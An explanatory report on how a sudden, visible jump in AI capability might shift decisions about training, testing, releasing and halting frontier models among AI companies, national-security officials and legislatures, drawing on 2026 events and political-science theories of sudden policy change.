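# How a sudden jump in AI capability would change who decides about AI

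## What a capability jump is and who decides about AI today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. They write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They are built by a handful of private companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and several firms in China. A lab trains a model by running vast amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers on thousands of specialised chips. It then tests the model, decides who gets access and when, and sets the terms of use. Governments are increasingly involved in some of these decisions, but in most countries the company still makes most of them.

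People disagree about whether that would still be true after a sudden jump in AI capability. Such a jump is at least worth planning for. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, by the AI policy writer Leicht, argues that progress may bring both plateaus and sudden gains, and warns against complacency during the plateaus. But people on every side of the dispute use its main terms loosely. "A jump" can mean a model far better than the last one, a model that frightens people, or a model that harms someone. "Deciding about AI" can mean anything from approving a training run to switching off a chatbot.

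### Size, visibility and harm

A capability jump is an advance in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the previous trend predicted. For example, if the best score on a hypothetical test has risen 10 points a year, the trend predicts a rise of a little under one point over the next month. If a new model gains 30 points in that month, the field has made three years of progress in one month. If the same gain took two years, it would be faster progress but hardly a jump, because the trend predicted 20 of those points and the other 10 put the field only one year ahead.

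There is no agreed cut-off for "much larger", but a sensible one compares the surprise with the forecast's usual error. If new models normally score within 2 points of the trend line, a model 3 points above it means little, while one 29 points above it means a great deal. The forecaster also has to choose the right kind of trend. If the length of tasks a model can do doubles every year, a rise from 8 hours to 16 is on trend, even though it adds twice as many hours as the previous rise from 4 to 8. A test's maximum score can also hide a jump, because a model that already scores 95 out of 100 cannot gain 30 points, however much its abilities have improved.

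A visible jump is a capability jump that people outside the company that made it can recognise when it happens. Many large advances could go unrecognised outside the lab at first because, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months in advance. Steady progress can also look like a jump. If a lab improved by 10 points a year but released nothing for three years, the public would see a 30-point jump on release day, and legislators would react to that apparent jump even though progress inside the company had been steady.

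Outsiders also differ in what they can notice. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI mostly as a search engine and for better emails, with an Anthropic data scientist who spends all day watching models beat the most optimistic expectations. A sudden advance in finding software flaws might alarm an intelligence agency without changing the manager's working day. This affects who decides, because if only security officials recognise a jump, nobody else has a reason to act on it.

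Whether a model causes harm is a separate question from how large or visible a capability jump is. A model that suddenly became good at proving theorems would count as a jump and might hurt nobody, and criminals can do damage with a model whose abilities are in line with the trend.

A visible jump also doesn't necessarily make AI a political priority. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is separate from their opinion on it. A voter can tell a pollster that AI companies need strict rules and then vote based on grocery prices. A jump might change that voter's priorities without changing their opinion. Salience can also rise when no model has changed. Axios describes members of Congress calling for new regulation within two days of a public warning by a departing Anthropic researcher.

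### Five decisions and who holds them

Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a question. For AI there are at least five questions to settle:

- whether to train a model, which commits the money and the chips;
- who tests it for dangerous abilities, and who sees the results;
- whether to release it, when, and to whom;
- whether to restrict its use, by customer, country or purpose;
- whether to halt it, by withdrawing a released model or stopping a training run.

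Authority over one of these can shift while authority over the others stays the same. For example, a government might insist on testing every model but leave the labs to decide what to train.

The table gives the main holder of each decision in December 2026.

| Decision | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Company | Company, which must notify the European Commission of the most powerful models | Company | Company, with state influence over the supply of computing power |
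| Test | Company; government testing is voluntary | Company has a duty to test the most powerful models; the Commission can run its own evaluations | Company; a government institute tests by agreement | Company, subject to state security reviews |
| Release | Company | Company, without advance approval | Company | Company, subject to state filing and registration |
| Restrict use | Company; Commerce Department through export controls | Company; the Commission can order restrictions | Company; existing regulators within their own fields | Company and state |
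| Halt | Company; export controls had this effect once, in June 2026 | Company; the Commission can order withdrawal from the EU market | Company; no power specific to AI | Company and state |

Some entries are less certain than others. Those for the European Union follow the AI Act as adopted in 2024, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models due to start in August 2026. Later amendments may have changed the details. Britain has no law specifically for frontier models, so its column describes cooperation more than law. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute was among the outside groups that spent weeks attacking the safeguards of one Anthropic model before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

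For China, the table relies on *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a commentary in The Cairo Review that lists model filing and registration, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, control over computing power and informal "administrative guidance" among the state's tools. The commentary argues that Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it can already steer one, and that a clumsy takeover could drive away the engineers the lab depends on. If that is right, the companies in the Chinese column are less independent of the state than those in the American column.

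No US federal law requires a lab to obtain permission before it trains or releases a model. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier models, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary testing and included a clause that nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

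That clause is narrower than it sounds because it leaves every other statute unchanged. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely basis is the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly.

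The US government halted an AI model for about three weeks, although the country has no law written for that purpose. Commerce withdrew the restriction once Anthropic had promised to take certain security measures, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

### Law, possession and the right to be asked

A table like this mostly records formal authority, the power given by law. The outcome also depends on practical authority, which belongs to whoever holds the model and knows the facts about it, and on influence, which belongs to those the decider must consult or at least cannot ignore.

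In June, different parties held these. Commerce apparently had the formal authority. Anthropic had the practical authority, since its staff ran the models and worked out what compliance required. The company also knew more about the alleged danger than it could learn from the government, whose letter gave no details. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts AI models for customers, had influence. The Cairo Review cites press reports that the business first alerted officials to the problem. The article concludes that labs, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a process, and that nobody could say who had the authority to release, delay or restrict a model.

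Anthropic objected to the directive but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statute to set out a transparent and fair process for blocking them. So at least one frontier lab accepts that some formal authority over releases should move to the government.

Government requests can partly substitute for rules in the meantime. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models, whatever the law requires. If companies don't feel free to refuse, a voluntary scheme gives officials real power over model releases, even though refusing would break no law.

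Outsiders have trouble judging how far this has gone because the terms are secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the companies at a White House briefing had agreed to the testing framework, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it by September 10. The public does not know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or which "trusted partners" get early access.

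Inside a government, too, the office with formal authority may not be the one that exercises it in practice. The American centre that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formally belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials in about April 2026 to help manage it, and the administration planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to another version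 of the same story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without that research, people outside the government have one fewer way to learn that a model has jumped ahead of the trend.

In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The president had met the heads of the largest AI companies a week earlier (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A president can give a new body influence by announcing it, but only a statute can give it power over private companies.

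### Three forecasts

Three forecasts compete over what a visible jump would do to this arrangement.

The first is that national-security officials would take charge. Presidents, defence departments and intelligence agencies would see frontier models as strategic assets and take over decisions about releasing, restricting and halting them, but the labs would stay privately owned.

The second is that voters and legislatures would take charge. A visible jump would draw enough public attention to AI that elected politicians would have to respond, and they would shift decisions about AI into laws that regulators and courts enforce.

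The third is that the companies would keep making the decisions. They would still have the models, the expertise and the money, and governments that depend on all three would settle for consultation and voluntary testing.

These forecasts disagree on five questions, and the first to arise is whether anyone outside the company sees the jump. If nobody does, the companies keep their authority by default. If only agencies with early access do, security officials gain a head start over legislators, who may hear of the advance months later or not at all. The Cairo Review lists a capability jump that regulators "learn about too late" among the events that could push Washington towards tighter control.

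Shocks may also not change policy at all. Attention can surge and fade while the law stays the same, which would favour the companies.

If policy does change, the forecasts differ on which institution gains. The executive can act faster. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was shutting off both models. A legislature has to assemble a majority, usually over months, and by then executive officials may have set up arrangements of their own. But Congress and other legislatures can create formal authority where none exists.

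Legislators are more likely to use that power if the public pushes them, and how much voters care about AI matters more than what they think of it. Broad support for regulation does little if almost nobody chooses a candidate based on it. The forecast that security officials will take charge does not depend on public pressure, since agencies can act on classified evidence with little public scrutiny.

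Finally, the forecasts differ on whether a change lasts. Officials can quickly reverse a decision they made quickly, as happened with Anthropic's three-week freeze. In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's export rule on AI, and it needed no vote in Congress. Just Security contrasts that hands-off stance with the Trump administration's sweeping directive a year later. A statute is harder to reverse, because repealing it takes another vote.

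## How political scientists explain sudden changes in policy

The three forecasts disagree about whether a shock would change policy and which institution would gain if it did. Political scientists have studied both questions for decades, often by following one issue through many years of hearings, laws and newspaper stories. They start from the observation that most government policy hardly changes from year to year but occasionally changes a great deal.

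Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the best-known explanation of sudden policy changes in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They used the term punctuated equilibrium for a pattern in which policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in bursts. The term comes from the biological work of Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who used it for species that barely change for most of their history and then change quickly. Biologists have disputed the original idea, but the political theory rests on separate evidence about governments.

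### How a policy monopoly forms and collapses

Presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, typically agency officials, members of a congressional committee and the interest groups with the most at stake. As Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), this lets a government handle thousands of issues at once. It also keeps most of them out of the news, so policy on them changes only in small steps.

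Sometimes one interest dominates the specialists, and the result is a policy monopoly, in which a small set of actors controls an issue. These actors are protected by a policy image, a widely accepted way of describing the issue. An effective image is simple and appeals to a value most people share, such as economic progress. According to Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), insiders may also keep outsiders away by presenting their issue as dull, or as too technical for anyone without training.

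Baumgartner and Jones used American nuclear power to show the full rise and fall of a policy monopoly. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and barred private industry from owning nuclear materials or reactors, according to the law journal article *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*. A 1954 law let electric utilities build reactors under licence. For most of the next two decades, the utilities, the commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled the issue. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an interlocking relationship that gave each of them a stake in the status quo.

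Few outsiders had a say. The Joint Committee made many basic decisions behind closed doors and then announced them, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982). Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that the line between its decisions and the commission's was blurred. Committee staff often moved to jobs at the commission, according to Power Magazine, which quotes his speech.

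An image of cheap power and expert control protected the triangle. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book, that Americans in 1955 believed nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they thought it dangerous. The new image gave new people a reason to take part. Reactor efficiency is a question for engineers, but radiation near a town also concerns its residents, its mayor and environmental lawyers.

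The newcomers had little chance of winning inside the commission, so they took the issue to other venues. A venue is an institution that can make binding decisions on an issue, such as an agency, a court or a legislature. The American system has many, so a group that loses in one can try another. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental effects when it licensed reactors. Critics also found allies in state governments and congressional committees outside the triangle.

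Each change then made the next one easier, a process called positive feedback. For example, a court ruling gives newspapers a story, the story gives a committee chair a reason to hold a hearing, and the hearing produces more stories. In quiet periods, negative feedback keeps policy stable, because insiders answer a complaint with a small adjustment and the pressure subsides. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its licensing work to a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three years later it also abolished the Joint Committee. Baumgartner and Jones called such an outcome "subsystem collapse". The web page *Subsystem collapse* reproduces their definition, which covers changes that let interests unfriendly to an industry into the policy process in critical ways.

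Baumgartner and colleagues also measured positive feedback in federal crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards, press coverage, public concern and hearings no longer moved together. The researchers don't try to say which of the three came first, because each was driving the others.

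Sudden shocks explain less of the nuclear case than they may seem to. Most American commentators date the country's doubts about nuclear power to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*. But Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission five years earlier, after years of argument had changed nuclear power's public image. If AI follows the same course, a jump in capability could have large effects after critics have won over much of the public, but almost none a few years earlier.

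AI also differs from the nuclear case. A few companies make most of the decisions, and they benefit from often being described as innovators in a race with China. However, they hold their authority mainly because no law gives it to anyone else. Congress has no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission to abolish. Anyone who wanted the companies' authority would have to build a new institution or stretch the powers of an existing one, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

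A jump might also strengthen the people already in charge. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish issues that gain attention through criticism from those that gain it through enthusiasm. In periods of enthusiasm, officials and industry build institutions that suit them both, as they did for nuclear power in the 1950s. An AI model that found a cure for a common cancer might create this kind of enthusiasm. The US government could respond with subsidies, cheaper electricity for data centres and an agency that favours the industry, and the labs would keep their authority.

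### Why governments respond late and then too much

Jones and Baumgartner later generalized the argument about monopolies, most fully in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Governments receive a constant flow of information, but two things make it hard to act on. Officials have to notice a problem, understand it and think of a solution, and their attention is limited. They also have to get the solution through committees, votes, vetoes and courts, which resist change. This resistance is called institutional friction. Together, limited attention and friction make governments respond too little for a long time and then too much.

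Suppose a government receives 10 reports of accidents with some product in the first month, 20 in the second, and 10 more each month after that. A government that responded in proportion would tighten the rules a little each month. But suppose passing new rules takes so much effort that legislators act only when monthly reports exceed the number the current rules were written for by more than 50. There are no rules at the start, so the gap is 10 in the first month. It reaches 50 in the fifth, and legislators still do nothing. In the sixth month the gap is 60, and they bring the rules up to date in one step.

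The response in month six is six times as large as that month's new information, which was 10 extra reports, as in every other month. The response could also be too large for the problem. Once legislators are paying attention, reporters follow, and members compete to look decisive. If they write rules fit for 90 reports when there are only 60, the government has overreacted. It will then do nothing more until month 15, when reports reach 150 and the gap between the reports and the rules is again above 50.

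In this example, a sudden shock would be a month in which reports rose by 60 at once. Legislators would act that month too. Someone who saw only the new law could not tell whether a shock or half a year of building pressure had caused it. Jones and Baumgartner compare this with earthquakes. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and the size of the quake depends mostly on that pressure and much less on the last small push.

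In practice, the threshold for government action also changes. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009), wars and economic crises make it harder for other issues to get attention, while issues related to one already on the agenda get it more easily. The same capability jump could therefore lead to a new law in a quiet year but only a single hearing during a recession. Governments also react only to what reaches them through channels such as the press, lobbyists and official statistics, so a jump has to be visible to them before any of this applies.

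### What the budget evidence shows

Researchers can test the theory without picking dramatic cases by measuring every change in a large set. Budgets suit this because governments record them each year in a common unit. In their 2006 essays, Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation, in American budget authority (the permission to spend that Congress grants) for 60 categories of programme from 1947 to 2003.

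If governments set spending according to conditions in the world, those changes should form a bell-shaped normal curve. Thousands of unrelated conditions affect how much a government needs to spend. In any year some get worse and others get better, and the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal curve even when the individual influences do not follow one. In a normal curve, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the average, and fewer than one in a million lie more than five away.

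The budget changes fit a normal curve poorly. A great many were close to zero, fewer than expected were moderate, and far more than expected were enormous. The mismatch remained when the researchers fitted the curve without the most extreme 5% of changes.

Kurtosis measures this shape. It is the average of each change's distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations and raised to the fourth power, which gives extreme values great weight. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. If 98 of 100 annual changes are zero, one is +10% and one is −10%, the average squared change is 2 and the average fourth power is 200, so kurtosis is 200 ÷ 2², or 50, and excess kurtosis is 47. In the 2009 study, American budget authority had a kurtosis of about 66, for an excess of about 63.

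A single outlier can raise that number a lot, so the 2009 study relies more on L-kurtosis, a version that outliers affect less. A normal curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated it for 32 kinds of government and political activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They expected values to rise as an issue moved from inputs such as elections and news coverage, through the policy process of bills, hearings and laws, to final budgets, because each stage adds friction. The table averages their published values by stage. It treats one Danish figure, printed as 0.025, as 0.25, because 0.025 is far too low to fit the ordinary kurtosis of the same series.

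| Average L-kurtosis | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Policy process | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Budgets | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

None of the 32 series was normally distributed, and budgets were far more uneven than anything else in all three countries. The evidence that unevenness rises steadily from stage to stage is weaker. In the United States, the first two stages have the same average, although ordinary kurtosis does rise from the first to the second.

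American executive orders and laws both score 0.25 on L-kurtosis, a measure of how unevenly attention moves between topics from year to year. On ordinary kurtosis, laws are more uneven, at 21 against 12 for executive orders. If procedure were the main source of friction, executive orders should follow events more smoothly than laws, because a president can issue one with a single signature while a law needs majorities in both houses. Neither score measures speed, so a president may still act first, but the scores suggest that presidents, too, ignore most issues most of the time.

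Researchers have since found the same general shape in several other democracies. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) argue in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* that the shape probably reflects how people and organisations process information, and that how extreme it is varies with each country's institutions. Most of this work covers Western democracies, so it is a poor guide to how China would respond to a jump in AI capability.

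### When a jump counts as a focusing event

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His full definition has five parts, and a sudden jump in AI capability fits some better than others.

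| Birkland's criterion | Does a capability jump meet it? |
|---|---|
| The event is sudden | Yes, if outsiders see it happen. A staged release can blur it |
| It is relatively rare | Usually, but a run of jumps close together would feel routine |
| It does harm, or suggests greater harm to come | Only if people see a danger in the new ability |
| The harm falls on a particular place or group | Rarely, since one model can affect users everywhere |
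| Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time | Often not, since labs and some officials may know weeks earlier |

The harm criterion matters most. Birkland studied events that caused obvious damage, such as oil spills. A jump in AI capability that has caused no harm meets the criterion only if people interpret it as a sign of future harm. Almost everyone who heard that a model could suddenly break into most company networks would expect future harm, but if a model could suddenly prove hard theorems, only people who already believe that general reasoning ability is dangerous would expect it.

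So a harmless jump is not a focusing event by itself. Somebody has to describe it convincingly as a warning, and others, including the company that made the model, can describe it as a triumph. This is the same contest over images, but it takes place within a few days. A warning shot, meaning an AI incident that reveals a danger while doing limited harm, fits Birkland's definition much better, because the damage has already settled part of the argument. Studies of what disasters changed therefore tend to overstate what a harmless jump would change.

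The last criterion, simultaneous discovery, affects who gains. Birkland argued that when everyone learns of an event at the same time, insiders lose their usual chance to prepare a response first. Security officials with early access to a model would get that chance back.

### Policy windows and fading attention

Even when an event draws attention, a policy change still needs a proposal. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three streams that run through government mostly independently: problems that officials have come to take seriously; proposals that specialists draft and refine for years, often with no prospect of passing them; and politics, including the public mood, elections and pressure from organised groups. When all three come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal that was politically impossible can be adopted.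 Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for the senators, officials, lobbyists, academics and others who wait for such moments and attach their favourite proposals to whichever problem is getting attention.

A capability jump mainly affects the problem stream. It doesn't produce a bill and may not change the public mood, so the outcome depends heavily on which proposals are ready and who is backing them. Export-control powers, for example, are already law. The bipartisan draft in Congress described above would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so a window for AI legislation could take authority away from California and New York as well as from companies.

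Elections also open policy windows, but apparently less often than expected. The 2009 study cites work by Peter John and Will Jennings on the Queen's Speech, which sets out a British government's plans for the coming year. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in the first year of a new government. This weakens one version of the second forecast, in which voters take charge by replacing the government. The other 21 shifts came from governments already in office, which may have been responding to public pressure or to something else.

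*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay by the economist Anthony Downs about American concern for the environment, describes how windows for policy change close. In his issue-attention cycle, only experts worry about a problem until a dramatic event alarms the public. People believe at first that the problem can be solved quickly, then gradually learn what a solution would cost and whom it would inconvenience. Interest declines, and for a long time afterward the issue gets little attention, except when it occasionally flares up.

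Downs thought public attention had lasting value even after it faded, because agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive it. Baumgartner and Jones put even more weight on this. They argue that a burst matters chiefly because it leaves behind new institutions, which then control the issue through the next quiet period. On either view, the practical question after a jump in AI capability is whether anyone creates a lasting institution before public attention fades, which may happen quickly.

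### Criticisms of the theory

The most obvious weakness of these explanations is hindsight. Historians can nearly always find an event shortly before a major law and call it the cause, and they rarely write about similar events that changed nothing. Three Mile Island shows how easily people can credit a vivid accident with an earlier change. The budget studies partly avoid this problem because they count every change in every category, so nobody has to decide which ones were important. But they show only that changes come in bursts, and cannot link a particular burst to a particular event.

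The explanation for the bursts is also open to dispute. Friction can produce many tiny changes and a few huge ones, but so can imitation. If officials copy each other, or every newspaper chases the same story, attention can surge without any build-up of pressure. The 2009 study acknowledges this, noting that news coverage was already uneven in all three countries even though editors can easily change topics. Combining steady programmes with volatile ones can also produce high kurtosis, even if each programme's changes follow their own normal curve, so high kurtosis is not proof of friction.

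Researchers have also had to soften the strongest statistical claims. The 2009 study plotted budget changes on logarithmic scales and took the roughly straight lines as evidence of a power law, a precise formula for how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on the 2009 study, warn against inferring power laws from such plots. The basic finding still stands, because budget changes can include far more extreme values than a normal distribution would without following that exact formula.

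The theory's largest limitation for forecasting AI policy is that it predicts bursts of change but not their timing or direction. Its founders accept this, writing in their 2006 essays that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They defend the theory as a model of whole political systems. Similarly, a seismologist can estimate how often large earthquakes hit a region without knowing the date of the next one.

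That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which direction policy will move. Widening a conflict doesn't reliably help the people who widened it. In an example from the 2006 essays, immigrant-rights groups in Europe won in national courts, but their opponents then took the issue to the European Union and reversed part of the gain. The size of an outside shock can also be a poor guide to its effect on policy. In one study by James True, who co-wrote the essays, domestic politics influenced American defence spending more than the collapse of the Soviet Union did. According to the essays, the theory has also become vaguer as researchers have stretched it to cover more cases.

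### Applications to AI

Two papers from 2026 apply punctuated equilibrium to AI technology rather than to AI policy. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras, with four epochs inside the current one, each beginning with a disruptive event. The latest is the "DeepSeek Moment", named after a Chinese lab. The hindsight problem is severe here, because anyone looking back over 80 years can choose the turning points and then find long periods between them. Two of the three authors work for a company, Ekta Inc., and the paper is mainly about which AI systems institutions will choose.

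*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) requires anyone who claims to have found a sudden advance to state which ability they measured, on which benchmark, and over what interval. These details would help identify a capability jump, since an advance that looks abrupt in yearly data may look gradual in monthly data. But the paper is about how technologies advance and how markets select them, and does not test how governments respond.

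Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, analysed 150 AI-related bills from the US Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024. Nearly two years after that Congress ended, AI labs still need no federal licence. Friction that holds back change while pressure builds would produce this pattern of many proposals and little binding law, but so would simple deadlock. The two look the same until it is clear whether a burst of policy change follows.

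A proper test would set the dates of capability jumps in advance, using forecasts of benchmark scores, and then compare the hearings, bills, executive orders and laws in the months after each jump with those in ordinary months. Until someone runs that test, the theory gives modest support to the forecast that companies would go on deciding, because existing arrangements survive in most years on most issues. But that base rate includes many years without any shock, so it probably understates the chance of change after a visible jump. The theory is little help in predicting whether security officials or legislators would decide instead, which depends on who hears about the jump first, who has usable legal powers and who has a proposal ready.

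## The view that national-security officials would take charge

Security officials would probably hear early about a jump in AI capability with military uses, and they already have legal powers to act on it. The forecast that they would take charge depends on four premises: the jump has military or cyber value, officials learn of it, the executive branch has tools to respond, and it can use them before a legislature acts. Events in 2026 gave each premise some support. But so far officials have used their powers to block models and shut out a supplier, which is much easier than running a lab.

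People who hold this view disagree about what "taking charge" means. It could mean nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, or soft nationalization, in which the state gains increasing control over labs that stay in private hands. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected gradual control and thought a new Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb) was unrealistic.

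### The four premises

Many commercial AI skills have military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a spy agency exploit them. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By June, the press had reported that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review concludes that a company that calls its model too dangerous for general release has conceded the main argument for state control. But a sudden advance in a skill with little military use, such as making films, would give national-security officials little reason to step in.

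National-security officials can learn of a jump in AI capability because their agencies are customers of the labs. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War. Anthropic also has engineers working inside the NSA, and the June executive order lets officials ask labs for early access. Few legislators have comparable access. But all of this access depends on the companies' cooperation, so officials may see only what a lab chooses to show them.

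The executive branch has at least four tools.

| Tool | What officials can do with it | Use on AI labs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put government orders first, allocate supplies, demand information | Biden used it in 2023 to make labs report safety tests; the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with it in 2026 |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a technology | The Fable 5 restriction in June 2026 |
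| Procurement | Set contract terms and exclude suppliers | The 2026 ban on Anthropic |
| Classification | Limit who may see information about a model | Classified testing under the June 2026 order |

Only the Defense Production Act could make an unwilling lab work for the government, and it is the least certain of the four. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the act's power to allocate goods has gone largely untested since the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether an order is legal depends on what the government demands. An order to supply an existing model on different terms might survive in court, but an order to retrain the model looks more like forcing a company to invent a new product.

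The executive's advantage in speed is clearer. In February 2026 the administration went from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products in three days, but Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from the trial court.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast, two years on

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this forecast in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant roughly a system that could do a decade of human research on AI methods in under a year. He thought officials would ignore the prospect until a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, and then act suddenly. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to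 provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

His model was the spring of 2020, when American leaders dismissed Covid-19 and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent more than 10% of GDP. His other example, the atomic bomb, shows that officials can be slow even after a warning. Albert Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 at first, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

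Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that part has held up fairly well. Mythos was close to the hacking demonstration he described, and the president has since set up a Super Intelligence Force. But the labs are still separate, competing companies, and no secure national project exists. His deadline runs to the end of 2028, so he could still be right, but a great deal would have to happen in two years. His scenario also needs Congress to fund it and act as a check, so it is less of a pure takeover by security officials than it first appears.

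The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also called for a Manhattan Project approach to advanced AI, according to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" among possible responses to superintelligence.

### How likely forecasters thought it was

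*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a three-hour online workshop in which Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put the question to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Each participant gave a private estimate with reasons, read everyone else's, discussed them and then revised their own. The organisers averaged the final estimates without requiring a consensus.

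Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit.

The average answer was 34%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The 34% breaks down as follows:

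- a government-led consortium of labs, 14%;
- a single private contractor, 9%;
- a government laboratory, 4%;
- a private lab nationalized partway through the project, 4%;
- a private lab compelled by law, 3%.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project if it existed. Multiplying this by the 34% average for the project itself gives about a 16% chance of a project that security officials both lead and own. But the definition excludes most of soft nationalization. For example, it would not count an arrangement in which the president could halt any training run but never received the model. On these forecasts, the chance that the government gains some power to halt training must therefore be at least 34%, and is probably higher.

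The participants' estimates mostly reflect opinions they already held. The organisers showed them 35 earlier American innovations, of which the government had led between 23% (past AI systems) and 78% (very expensive projects), depending on the category. Weighting the categories equally implied a 59% chance of a government-led project, but participants barely changed their estimates. One reason they gave for low estimates was that a tenfold research speed-up would not be eye-catching, so officials might react too late. A visible jump would weaken that reason, so 34% may be too low for this case.

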